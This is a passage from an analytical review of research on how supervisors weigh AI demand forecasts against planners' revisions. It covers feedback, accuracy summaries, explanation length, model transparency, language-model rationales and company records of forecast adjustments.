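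Harvey and De Baets's first experiment used time series but asked people to choose, and the disagreement about feedback disappeared. A company therefore can't assume that working with sales histories protects its supervisors from the 2015 effect. But the experiment changed only half of the comparison. A complete test would also give people algorithmic advice in a cue-based task and check whether feedback made them use it more.

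The two kinds of decision may differ because of how people treat the algorithm before they get feedback. Someone who has to choose, and has never seen the algorithm at work, may expect it to be nearly perfect, so feedback can only disappoint them. Someone who receives advice has already made a forecast and usually gives the advice too little weight, so feedback can show them how much more accurate they would have been if they had followed it more closely. This would fit De Baets and Harvey's earlier finding that people followed good models more readily with experience. It would not explain why Lim and O'Connor's participants, who also received a forecast as advice, relied more on their own forecasts over time.

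In the second experiment, which is the most useful for designing a supervisor's screen, Harvey and De Baets gave people guidance showing how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were, and found that it could eliminate the effects of feedback. This is a sensible response if the guidance summarises a long record. Suppose the AI forecast has been closer than the human one in 240 of the last 400 weeks, or 60%, but is closer in only 3 of the next 10. Its full record is then 243 out of 410, or 59%. Someone who had seen only those ten weeks would think that the AI forecast is closer 30% of the time.

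Guidance can eliminate the effect of feedback without leading more people to pick the better forecast. In a hypothetical example where the algorithm is more accurate, 60% of people choose it without feedback and 40% choose it with feedback. Guidance could remove that difference by raising both figures to 75%, which would improve people's choices, or by lowering the first figure to 40%, which would make them worse.

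Two further experiments showed that the labels on the forecasts also influence which one people choose, so a designer who adds an accuracy figure to the screen should also test the labels.

### Advice that already combines a person and an algorithm

A planner has usually seen the AI forecast before revising it, so the revision combines human and AI input. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) studied how people treat advice from such combinations, which they call human-in-the-loop systems. Participants made an estimate, received advice from a human-in-the-loop system, an algorithm or a human expert, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers varied whether participants received explicit information about the advice's accuracy.

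Participants expected the human-in-the-loop advice to be the most accurate, but they did not use it more than advice from the other sources. They used advice from all three sources more when they were given explicit information about accuracy. They also used the more accurate sources more, regardless of type. For any one source, participants who thought it was more accurate used it more.

As with the "adjusted" label in the experiment by Önkal and colleagues, human review affected what people thought more than what they did.

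The increase for all three sources cannot apply directly to supervisors, who can pick one forecast more often only by picking the other less often. The finding that people used the more accurate sources more could still apply. It suggests that supervisors would favour the forecast with the better record if the screen showed both records. It doesn't show that they would do so when the records are close, or when the planner gives them a persuasive story.

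### One bad week or an average

When people had to choose one source, watching single results made them less likely to choose the better one, which made them less accurate. Summary figures have had better results for reliance. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reviews several studies in which people trusted an AI system more when they saw that its accuracy was high. There is less evidence that summary figures improve people's accuracy. The same review describes an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which accuracy information significantly raised trust but had only a modest effect on performance.

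Raising trust for its own sake is also risky. In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier point out that research on encouraging people to use algorithms has largely ignored the risk that the advice is bad.

Supervisors who see results one at a time rely heavily on memory, which one large error can dominate. A summary can also mislead, depending on what it counts. The figures below are invented.

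| | AI forecast | Planner's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each of nine ordinary weeks | 5 bottles | 12 bottles |
| Error in one bad week | 90 bottles | 12 bottles |
| Average error | 13.5 bottles | 12 bottles |
| Weeks with the smaller error | 9 | 1 |

The planner's average error is slightly lower than the AI's, by 1.5 bottles. The improvement probability, which supervisors saw in the central study, is only 10% and strongly favours the AI forecast. It is also far more salient than the difference in average error because it is 40 points from an even chance. A supervisor who wants to be right as often as possible should use the AI forecast every week, but one who must avoid another 90-bottle miss should not.

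People may not weigh errors in proportion to their size. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti in which people became less sensitive to each extra unit of error as errors grew. Such people may prefer a forecaster who is off by 0 one week and 20 the next to one who is off by 9 both times, although the second has the smaller average error. They would see the perfect week in a list of single results but not in an average. This reduced sensitivity probably doesn't fully explain algorithm aversion, because people in the 2015 studies thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right, even in groups that mostly avoided the model.

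Single results show the circumstances of each miss, which an overall average leaves out. If the bad week had a promotion that the AI system had no data on, the supervisor can learn to use the planner's revision in promotion weeks and the AI forecast in other weeks. The supervisor could learn the same thing from a summary split by type of week, without relying on memory, provided it covered enough promotions.

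A summary covering a long period is also slow to show that something has changed. Suppose the AI forecast has beaten the planner's in 240 of 400 weeks when a competitor opens next door, and then wins only 6 of the next 20. Its overall figure slips from 60% to 59%, while its figure for the last 20 weeks is 30%. If it were still winning 60% of weeks, it would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so the supervisor has good reason to worry. Petropoulos and colleagues report that feedback on biases in people's adjustments over several recent periods may improve their judgment, but that it is less useful where people rarely intervene. A short window also raises false alarms, because an AI forecast that still wins 60% of weeks will fall behind the planner in about 13% of 20-week windows.

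## Experiments on how much to explain

A track record shows a supervisor how often the AI's forecasts have been right, and an explanation can add the reason this week's forecast is 100 bottles. The designer has to decide how much the explanation reveals and how to word it. Those choices can change how readily people accept a forecast without improving the final number.

### Length and tone

In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system), Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) varied only the wording of the explanations. They gave 116 business students at Bilkent University a booklet with 30 charts of what looked like real share prices. Each chart came with a point forecast for the next week, a 95% interval forecast and an explanation. Students could keep or change either forecast. They earned course credit for taking part, but no money for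 accuracy.

One explanation was that a new government subsidy had caused a recent rise, that the rise was excessive and that a fall would follow. The short version was about a line long. The long version was four or five lines and added that the government had announced the subsidy in week 20 and that it covered some of the company's products. A confident version used words such as "certainly", while in a hesitant one the subsidy "may have" caused the rise.

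There was no subsidy. The researchers had generated the prices from a trend plus random noise, and a standard statistical method had produced the forecasts. The story, whatever its length, contained no information about next week's price, so any effect it had on the students was persuasion.

| Explanation | Point forecasts changed | Average change to point forecast | Intervals changed | Average change to interval width |
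|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hesitant | 42.0% | 4.7% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Long, hesitant | 44.7% | 4.3% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 4.1% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 4.1% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

The averages count an unchanged forecast as a change of zero. For point forecasts, neither length nor tone made a significant difference. For intervals, the effect of length seemed to depend on tone. Students changed more intervals when a hesitant explanation was long, but fewer when a confident explanation was long.

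Gönül and colleagues conclude that long, confident explanations are the most influential. Their figures support this for the size of the changes to intervals, but students left the interval alone most often after a short, hesitant explanation. The interval results are also unreliable because Gönül and colleagues, like Önkal and colleagues, treated each student's judgments as independent in their tests. If those judgments had a correlation of only 0.1, the test statistic for how often students changed intervals would fall from 2.5 to about 1.3. It is also somewhat unclear which group is which, because the paper lists 30 students for long, hesitant explanations and 28 for long, confident ones, but its counts imply 29 and 30.

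Every student received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having one matters, but other studies suggest that it does. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, led by Michael Lawrence, in which people accepted a forecast more readily when it came with an explanation, whether technical or managerial. An expert's reasons had a similar effect on students who received forecasts that had already been adjusted. People may want a reason without caring much about its length.

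Participants seem to care whether they find an explanation useful. A subgroup of 47 students rated each explanation, and both acceptance and accuracy varied greatly with their ratings.

| Student's rating of the explanation | Point forecasts changed | Error of final point forecast (MAPE) | Final intervals containing the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% | 71.8% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 19.8% | 80.4% |
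| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% | 84.8% |

Students who liked the story probably left a sound statistical forecast alone, and would have done the same with a poor one. The explanations were made up, so this is more likely than that good explanations improve forecasts. The charts also differed in how noisy they were. A wildly fluctuating price is harder to forecast whatever the explanation, and a story about it is probably less convincing. The paper doesn't compare accuracy across the four kinds of explanation, so its results on length and tone cover only acceptance.

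### Showing how the forecast is built

The students read a story about the share price. A forecasting support system can instead give a true explanation by showing the arithmetic behind its number. Leif Feddersen tested this in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* with about 230 people recruited online in the United States who worked in management or sales or aimed to.

Each person played a product manager and signed off on 14-day forecasts for three food products, based on real sales from Walmart stores. The forecasts came from Prophet, a program that starts with a general level of sales and adds separate effects for the time of year, the day of the week and special events. For Memorial Day in 2016, a Monday, the level for one product was 72 units. Prophet subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for Mondays, then added 43.1 for the holiday, for a forecast of about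 70.

One group used an opaque display, which showed past sales and the forecast but not the forecast's components. Another used a transparent display, which showed every component. The third used an adjustable display, which showed the components and also let people edit them, for instance by redrawing the weekly pattern. In all three groups, people could drag the forecast for any single day up or down.

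| | Opaque | Transparent | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts adjusted | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Adjustment volume | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Error relative to the model | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of that relative error | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

Adjustment volume is the total amount by which people moved a forecast, divided by the total movement that would have made it perfect. A value of 0.38 means they moved it 38% as far as a perfect correction would have, though often in the wrong direction. A relative error above 1 means the final forecast was worse than the unadjusted one.

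People who could see the components adjusted the forecasts less, but all three groups made them worse on average, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. A modest effect is still possible, because the spread of the results suggests the true difference between the opaque and transparent displays could range from roughly 4 points in favour of the opaque one to 8 in favour of the transparent one.

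The adjustable display had the lowest share of adjusted forecasts but still did slightly worse than the other two, because the adjustments people made with it were larger. Dividing the volume by the share adjusted gives an average volume per adjusted forecast of about 0.44 with the opaque display, 0.32 with the transparent one and 0.52 with the adjustable one. Editing a component changes many days at once, so raising the general level by 10 units adds 10 to all 14 daily forecasts. Four of the five largest adjustments in the study came from people using the adjustable display, and they had edited only components.

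### Why the participants could hardly win

Nobody in Feddersen's experiment knew anything about the products beyond what was on the chart. Suppose the model already makes the best possible use of past sales, and the remaining error is pure chance with variance $\sigma^2$. If someone with no other information moves the forecast by $a$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + a^2$$

so a change in either direction makes the forecast worse on average. With a typical chance error of 20 units, moving the forecast by 10 raises the root mean squared error from 20 to about 22.4. People could improve on the model only where it had misread the sales history. This did happen with one product, whose forecast was visibly too low, and people's adjustments improved it considerably. In general, adjustments helped on average only for products where a much simpler statistical method would have beaten Prophet.

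The bonus made matters worse. Participants earned 20 cents for each percentage point they cut from the model's error, up to a dollar per product, and lost nothing if they increased it. They earned no bonus if they approved the forecast unchanged. A wild guess with a 30% chance of cutting the error by five points earned 30 cents on average, even if it was very likely to ruin the forecast. Feddersen chose this scheme because some companies also notice successful adjustments and forget the others, and describes the result as a worst case.

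It also means that the share of forecasts adjusted is a poor measure of distrust. People with the opaque display reported being more motivated by the bonus than people with the adjustable display did. Feddersen suspects that experienced online workers had picked the opaque version because it took less time and so paid more per hour. If so, some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.62 comes from differences in who took part in each group. Some may also come from fatigue, since people who have just worked through a complicated tutorial may feel they have done enough.

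If a company asked its planners which of these displays to use, it would probably choose the opaque one. People who used that display were the most satisfied and reported the best understanding of the model, although nobody had told them how it worked. Those who could edit the components reported the worst understanding, perhaps because they had become aware of how much there was to understand. Many people with the two more detailed displays wrote that they saw the tool's value but wanted more time or instruction.

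Breaking a forecast into parts has worked better in other settings. Feddersen cites a 1990 study by Edmundson, in which software guided people through identifying the trend and seasonal pattern before they made their own forecasts. Their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured judgment and about as good as statistical methods. In a 2010 study by Marmier and Cheikhrouhou, experts sorted their knowledge of coming events into categories, and adding this knowledge to a statistical forecast improved it significantly. Edmundson's participants did not start with a good forecast that they could make worse, and the experts in the 2010 study had information that the statistical forecast lacked.

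### When the method looks too simple

Transparency is a popular remedy for algorithm aversion, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) calls it promising, but it can backfire if people are unimpressed by what they see. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Lehmann and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and transparency. People who thought an algorithm was too simple for the task used its advice much less, while thinking it too complex had no significant effect.

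Simple forecasting methods are often hard to beat. Simple exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent sales more weight, outperformed Prophet on some of Feddersen's products. But a supervisor who learns that the iced-tea forecast of 100 is just the average of the last four weeks may well think that anyone could have done that, and pick the planner's 130. How sophisticated a method looks is a poor guide to how well it forecasts a particular product, so a company that reveals a simple method would do well to show its accuracy record alongside it.

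The asymmetry is also a little worrying because, if people don't penalize an algorithm for looking too complex, a company can protect a bad forecast from scrutiny by describing it in terms nobody understands.

### Telling people what the algorithm knows

A planner who wants to use private knowledge well has to know what the AI system has already taken into account, which is much narrower than knowing how the system works.

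Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend not to make this distinction. They take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keep the weight about the same whether or not they know something useful. With $h$ for the person's own forecast, $f$ for the algorithm's and $w$ for the fixed weight,

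$$\text{final forecast} = w h + (1-w) f$$

The trouble with a fixed weight is easiest to see in two different weeks. The figures are invented.

| | Week with a sports day | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecast, from past sales only | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own forecast | 130 | 120 |
| Best forecast, given everything known | 130 | 100 |
| Average of the two, with $w$ = 0.5 | 115 | 110 |
| Average of the two, with $w$ = 0.1 | 103 | 102 |

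In the first week, the planner knows about the sports day and the AI system does not. In the second, the planner has only seen a pattern in random ups and downs. Equal weights put the forecast 15 bottles too low in the first week and 10 too high in the second. Giving the AI system more weight nearly removes the second error but raises the first to 27 bottles. No fixed weight works for both weeks, because the planner should give their own judgment a weight of 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

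The average weight of advice would not show this problem. If there is news in half the weeks, a planner who gives the advice half weight every week has the same average as one who makes full use of the news when there is some and otherwise leaves the forecast unchanged.

Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants to predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions, and found that fixed weighting raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Their second experiment tested what they call feature transparency, which means revealing the inputs an algorithm uses, even if the algorithm itself remains a black box. This helped people judge when and how far to depart from the algorithm's predictions, and it cut prediction error by 25%. A third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop people from averaging at all and have them depart from the algorithm only based on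 their private information, which cut error by 34%.

In the example, that last approach means starting from 100 and asking what the AI system has missed, which is 30 bottles in the first week and nothing in the second. In an experiment in 2000, Goodwin had less success asking people how much to add to or subtract from a statistical forecast. Planners who are asked only for the size of a change get no guidance on which reasons justify one, and those who see patterns in noise will adjust for them.

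Feddersen found no significant gain in accuracy from displaying every component, while Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a list of inputs, which reveals much less, cut the error by a quarter. This doesn't mean that lists are better than breakdowns, because the participants in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study had private information to compare with the list, while Feddersen's had nothing to compare the components with.

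For planners who do have news that could affect sales, a breakdown of the forecast might well be more useful than a list of its inputs. A list may show that the system uses the school calendar, but not whether it has learned how a sports day affects sales at a particular shop. If a breakdown shows 43 units added for Memorial Day, a planner who was about to add 40 for the same holiday can see that the forecast already includes it.

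Supervisors can use the same information even though they can't add 30 bottles themselves. If the planner's reason is the sports day, the supervisor should lean towards the AI forecast when the school calendar is among the AI system's inputs, and give the revision more credit when it isn't. A company that records planners' reasons could calculate separate improvement probabilities for adjustments based on information the AI system uses and for those based on information it doesn't. This would probably separate good adjustments from bad ones better than splitting them further by size, but none of these experiments tested it.

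People may not seek out such explanations. In an experiment on loan decisions, Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how their decisions would change depending on what the explanation revealed. In the main experiment, the explanations could reveal that the AI system penalised non-White or female borrowers, which gave some participants a motive not to look. Participants whose pay depended on repayment wanted the system's predictions but avoided its explanations, though less so when the explanations seemed purely financial.

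A supervisor under pressure to approve a high forecast might prefer not to know that the model already includes the planner's reason, so it seems safer to put the list of inputs on the main screen than behind a button.

### Written reasons from language models

A supervisor can check a list of inputs, though it is dull to read. A language model can write a lively paragraph supporting almost any recommendation, including a wrong one, and the paragraph might not describe how the system reached that recommendation.

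In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested how much the quality of a language-model assistant matters to human forecasters. They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an assistant to consult. They instructed one assistant to follow the habits of very good forecasters and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. People with either assistant were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, whose assistant used a weaker model and gave no numerical forecasts. People with the better-instructed assistant had a larger lead in an exploratory analysis that left out one unusual question.

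So even an assistant deliberately given bad habits helped, presumably because the underlying model still had a good deal of information that its users lacked. But the experiment compared whole assistants, including their facts, figures and conversation, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reasons they gave.

A field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, isolates the effect of giving reasons much better. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 real entries to a global health competition for the next round. Some of the screening criteria were objective and others were subjective. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation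 with a written rationale.

With either form of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. On subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale therefore had more influence when screeners had less to check it against. Experts were as susceptible as volunteers.

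A more hopeful finding from mouse-tracking data is that screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. But screeners were not assigned to click more, and someone who already doubts a recommendation will look harder for reasons to overrule it, so the clicking may have resulted from doubt rather than caused it.

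*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,002 screening decisions from the experiment. Decisions in both AI conditions were better than those made without AI, but despite greater compliance, decisions with rationales were no better than decisions with bare recommendations. Rationales also appeared to lead people to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

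According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version of the research concludes that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including mistaken ones. Although both versions describe the same experiment, they disagree about whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI. They agree that adding the rationale increased compliance without improving decisions. A recommendation to reject counted as mistaken if an independent panel of experts would have let the entry through. That standard is itself a human judgment, and nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

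The newer version, as Wright quotes it, blames rationales for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a possible example from an eye-tracking experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's advice on a hospital shift plan. When given an explanation, they spent more of their attention on it and less on the plan. They liked having the explanation, and several said it made them more willing to act on the advice, but it did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Like the students who expected an "adjusted" label to influence them, they were poor judges of what affected their decisions.

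*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes work by Martens and colleagues, who had language models turn technical explanations into stories. Some of these explanations came from SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among its inputs. General users found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases for SHAP. Their understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve a great deal, but they agreed with the AI system no more or less often. Such stories have something true to convey because they translate a real breakdown of the prediction, unlike a rationale that a language model composes to fit its own verdict.

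None of these studies asked a supervisor to choose between two demand forecasts, but a new imbalance is easy to foresee. The AI's forecast of 100 comes with a polished paragraph about cooling weather and softening demand, while the planner's forecast of 130 comes with only the words "school sports day". If supervisors respond to fluency, the AI forecast gains an advantage unrelated to its accuracy. The planner can offset this by asking a language model to write up the sports day, which leaves the supervisor comparing two well-written explanations.

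### Separating information from persuasion

Whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them depends on what it does when the AI system is wrong. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI forecast is the better of the two. Let $a$ be the share of those cases in which the supervisor accepts it, and $b$ the share in which the supervisor accepts it when it is the worse one. The supervisor is right in

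$$qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

of all cases. An explanation that only persuades raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, which improves decisions only if the AI forecast is usually the better one. An explanation that informs widens the gap between $a$ and $b$.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) includes figures that allow this comparison. They show how often participants switched to the AI's suggestion when it differed from their first choice.

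| Type of explanation and participant | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

Inexperienced people who read a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion about three quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced people were harder to persuade and better at telling good suggestions from bad. But with bar charts, experienced people switched more often when the AI was wrong, so experience doesn't protect people with every kind of explanation. Participants reported their own experience, and more experienced participants may have differed in other ways.

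Suppose people with these switching rates had to choose between two options, as a supervisor does. If the AI were right in half of the disagreements, the experienced readers of text would be right 57% of the time and the inexperienced ones 52%. If the AI were right in 70% of disagreements, the experienced readers would be right 55% of the time and the inexperienced ones 62%. The inexperienced readers, who are more gullible, do better whenever the AI is right in more than about 59% of disagreements. In an experiment with a very accurate AI system, persuading people regardless of whether the AI is right can therefore look like a success.

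*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a gain that may be of this kind. It tested AI advice based on several modalities, or kinds of input. Participants saw the advice either as one combined recommendation or split by modality, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for split advice. The overall effect was borderline, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio begins at 1.00.

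When the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. The drop was not significant, but the interval includes a substantial fall, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice. Splitting the advice measurably reduced how often people corrected wrong advice, so finer detail seems to have made them more inclined to accept it.

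If planners' revisions help about as often as they hurt, persuading a supervisor to accept more AI forecasts does little to improve their choices. For example, if the revision is the better choice in 52% of cases, the AI forecast is better in the other 48% ($q$). A paragraph that raises acceptance of good and bad AI forecasts alike by 20 points then lowers the share of right choices by 0.8 points. An explanation that raised acceptance of good AI forecasts by 10 points and reduced acceptance of bad ones by 10 would raise that share by 10 points, whatever the value of $q$.

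The explanations most likely to do this include something the supervisor can compare with what the planner has reported, such as the inputs the AI system used or the number of units it added for a holiday. If the planner has no news and the supervisor knows nothing about the shop, the supervisor has nothing to compare these details with, and a longer explanation can only make the forecast sound more or less believable.

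A company can find out which kind of explanation it has by testing the real one against an empty one of the same length and tone, on past weeks where it already knows the sales. The invented subsidy is a good model for the empty version. If supervisors who read the empty version accept as many bad AI forecasts and reject as many good ones as those who read the real explanation, the real explanation gave supervisors no information they could use.

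## Company records and field experiments

A company has to count how often its past adjustments improved forecasts before it can show supervisors an improvement probability. Researchers have done this with records from several companies, and their results show roughly what figures accurate guidance would contain.

For *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (2022), Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl obtained 30 million forecasts for 2019 from a large European grocery retailer and a leading AI provider. Each forecast covered one product in one shop on one day. According to Kühne Logistics University, planners changed about 1.5 million of them (5%).

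The researchers first studied what led planners to adjust a forecast, and then what made an adjustment good or bad. For both questions they began with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree splits the records by a series of questions, such as whether the product is on discount and then whether the planner raised the forecast. A random forest is good at showing which variables matter but hard to read, so they then used a single decision tree to see how the variables work together. Each branch ends in a particular kind of adjustment with its own success rate, which is the information that detailed guidance needs.

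Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in planners' adjustments. Planners made large increases fairly often, but these were often inaccurate. Large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate. Overall, planners did not make the forecasts more accurate, and only half of their changes helped. A supervisor who knew only that 50% figure could not tell which changes would help, so guidance at this retailer would have to be more detailed to be useful.

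KLU attributes the poor results to planners being too optimistic and correcting for weather and discounts that the AI system had already taken into account. But part of the difference between increases and decreases could arise even if planners were unbiased. Suppose a shop sells an average of one jar of expensive honey a day, at random, and the AI forecast is 1. A planner with no extra information who lowers the forecast to 0.5 will improve it on the days when the shop sells none, about 37% of the time. One who raises it to 1.5 will improve it on the days when the shop sells two or more, about 26% of the time. Slow sellers like this are probably common in daily forecasts for single shops.

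### The pattern in other companies

Fildes and colleagues pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and analysed them in the same way. Increases to forecasts were more likely to make them worse, while decreases typically improved them, particularly when they were large. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a 2009 article, had already reported much the same for more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Some of those forecasts may also be in the pooled data. In those companies, increases went in the wrong direction more often than decreases did.

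The 2009 article also found that larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Raising a forecast from 100 bottles to 102 makes it more accurate whenever sales are above 101, so the planner needs to get little more than the direction right. If such changes don't help, the planner probably had no real information about the direction.

Results vary widely around the average across companies. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites an earlier version of the pooled study, in which the figure for improved accuracy, apparently a share of products, ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. Companies also differ in how often they adjust. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a food manufacturer that adjusted 91% of its forecasts and a retailer that adjusted about 8%. The retailer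 had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so even 8% meant over 500 changes a week for each of them. An average adjustment therefore means something different at each company, and neither could safely assume that its adjustments improve accuracy as often as the other's do.

Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) gave one example of what prompts adjustments, a large error in the previous forecast. If the AI forecast 100 bottles last week and the shop sold 130 by chance, the best forecast for this week is still 100, and a planner who raises it is reacting to noise.

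Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias afterwards improved them. If a company's planners have made increases twice as large as they should be, a simple correction would halve each new increase. If they raised a forecast from 100 bottles to 130, the corrected forecast would be 115, and the supervisor would choose between 100 and 115. The halved increase makes the forecast more accurate if sales are above 107.5, whereas the full increase does so only if sales are above 115.

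Shrinking an adjustment in this way cannot lower its improvement probability, because the smaller change helps in every week in which the larger one would have helped. This is true even of an increase that was already the right size. A company that used the improvement probability to decide how far to shrink adjustments would therefore shrink them almost to nothing, so it should use the average error instead.

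Correction is one of several ways to combine human and algorithmic forecasts. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) tested a method in which the algorithm learns from human judgments how much weight to give them. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this method was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast, correcting their judgment or simply combining the two forecasts. A low improvement probability may therefore mean that the company is using the planner's knowledge badly, rather than that the planner has none.

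### What records leave out

A company can compare the AI forecast and the planner's revision with sales, but sales understate demand when stock runs out. Suppose a planner lowers the iced-tea forecast from 100 to 70, the shop stocks 70 bottles, and customers want 100. The shop sells out, and the record shows a perfect revision and an AI forecast that was 30 too high. Sales records can therefore make decreases look more accurate than they were, unless the shop keeps spare stock or the analyst leaves out the days when it sold out. Increases don't get this advantage, because the extra stock lets the shop see how much customers want.

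Comparing planners is also difficult. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, notes that companies may give difficult cases to particular reviewers, so a link between overrides and errors does not show that the reviewer caused the errors. The best planner may have the worst figures because that planner gets the products that are hardest to forecast. The paper recommends keeping every version of the forecast and reporting results by reason and difficulty.

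Company records also don't show why a certain kind of adjustment works. Large decreases may improve forecasts because planners make them only when they have solid news, such as a road closure outside the shop. In that case, the adjustment's direction and size are only signs that the planner had such news. A supervisor can still use those signs, but if the company encouraged planners to make more large decreases, the extra ones would probably be based on weaker information and succeed less often.

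Planners may also have aims other than accuracy. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the synergies in human-AI hybrids*, analysed over 1.4 million forecasting decisions made over 69 months at a bakery business. Staff quickly came to rely on the new AI forecasts, which reduced errors, but their overrides made the forecasts worse overall. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined data on almost a million decisions at a bakery chain with interviews. Bakers deliberately overrode forecasts, partly because they had sensory information the AI system lacked and partly for reasons of craft unrelated to economic efficiency. In an accuracy record, an override made for reasons of craft counts as a mistake even if it achieved what the baker wanted.

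A company can answer some of these questions by experiment. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments that varied whether the price changes staff proposed took effect. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. Because staff still proposed changes that were then blocked, researchers can compare outcomes, including sales, when similar proposals did and did not take effect.

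### A field experiment with three levels of human involvement

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a 50-week experiment at a multinational consumer goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three groups. For 873 products, the AI system forecast demand without human changes. For another 746, forecasters could intervene at two of the six forecasting steps: estimating the customer's share of demand in each region, and deciding how to weight the company's forecast against the customer's. For the remaining 269, they could intervene at all six. This last group was smaller because it required more work from the 15 forecasters.

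| Average error | New products, 2 weeks ahead | Established products, 2 weeks ahead | New products, 13 weeks ahead | Established products, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human changes | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| Changes at two steps | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| Changes at all six steps | 1.99 | 0.55 | 2.23 | 0.78 |

New products are those launched less than six months earlier. The two-week figures are mean absolute percentage errors, so 0.81 means 81%.

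Involving people at all six steps more than doubled the error for new products but halved it for established products forecast 13 weeks ahead. Two-week forecasts for established products were most accurate when people could intervene at only two steps, and intervening at all six was no better than not intervening. Revilla and colleagues argue that noise easily misleads people when there is little history or the forecast is for the near future, and that people's knowledge of the product is more useful over longer periods.

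The 13-week measure is somewhat unclear. The paper treats lower numbers as better but seems to describe the measure as forecast demand divided by actual demand, in which case a perfect score would be 1. The main result is the same either way, because for established products 0.78 is closer to 1 than 1.35 or 1.59 is, and for new products 2.23 is by far the furthest from 1.

A better reason for caution is that the analysis used only the results for week 50, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted shopping in China. Another is that the estimates for full involvement with new products are probably based on only about 70 of them, since 27% of all the products were new.

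The experiment also tested a broader intervention than a supervisor's choice between two finished numbers, because forecasters changed ratios and weights inside the process. Still, it suggests that guidance should distinguish products by age and forecasts by how far ahead they are made. Splitting past adjustments only by direction and size would miss both distinctions.

### When overrides raise profit

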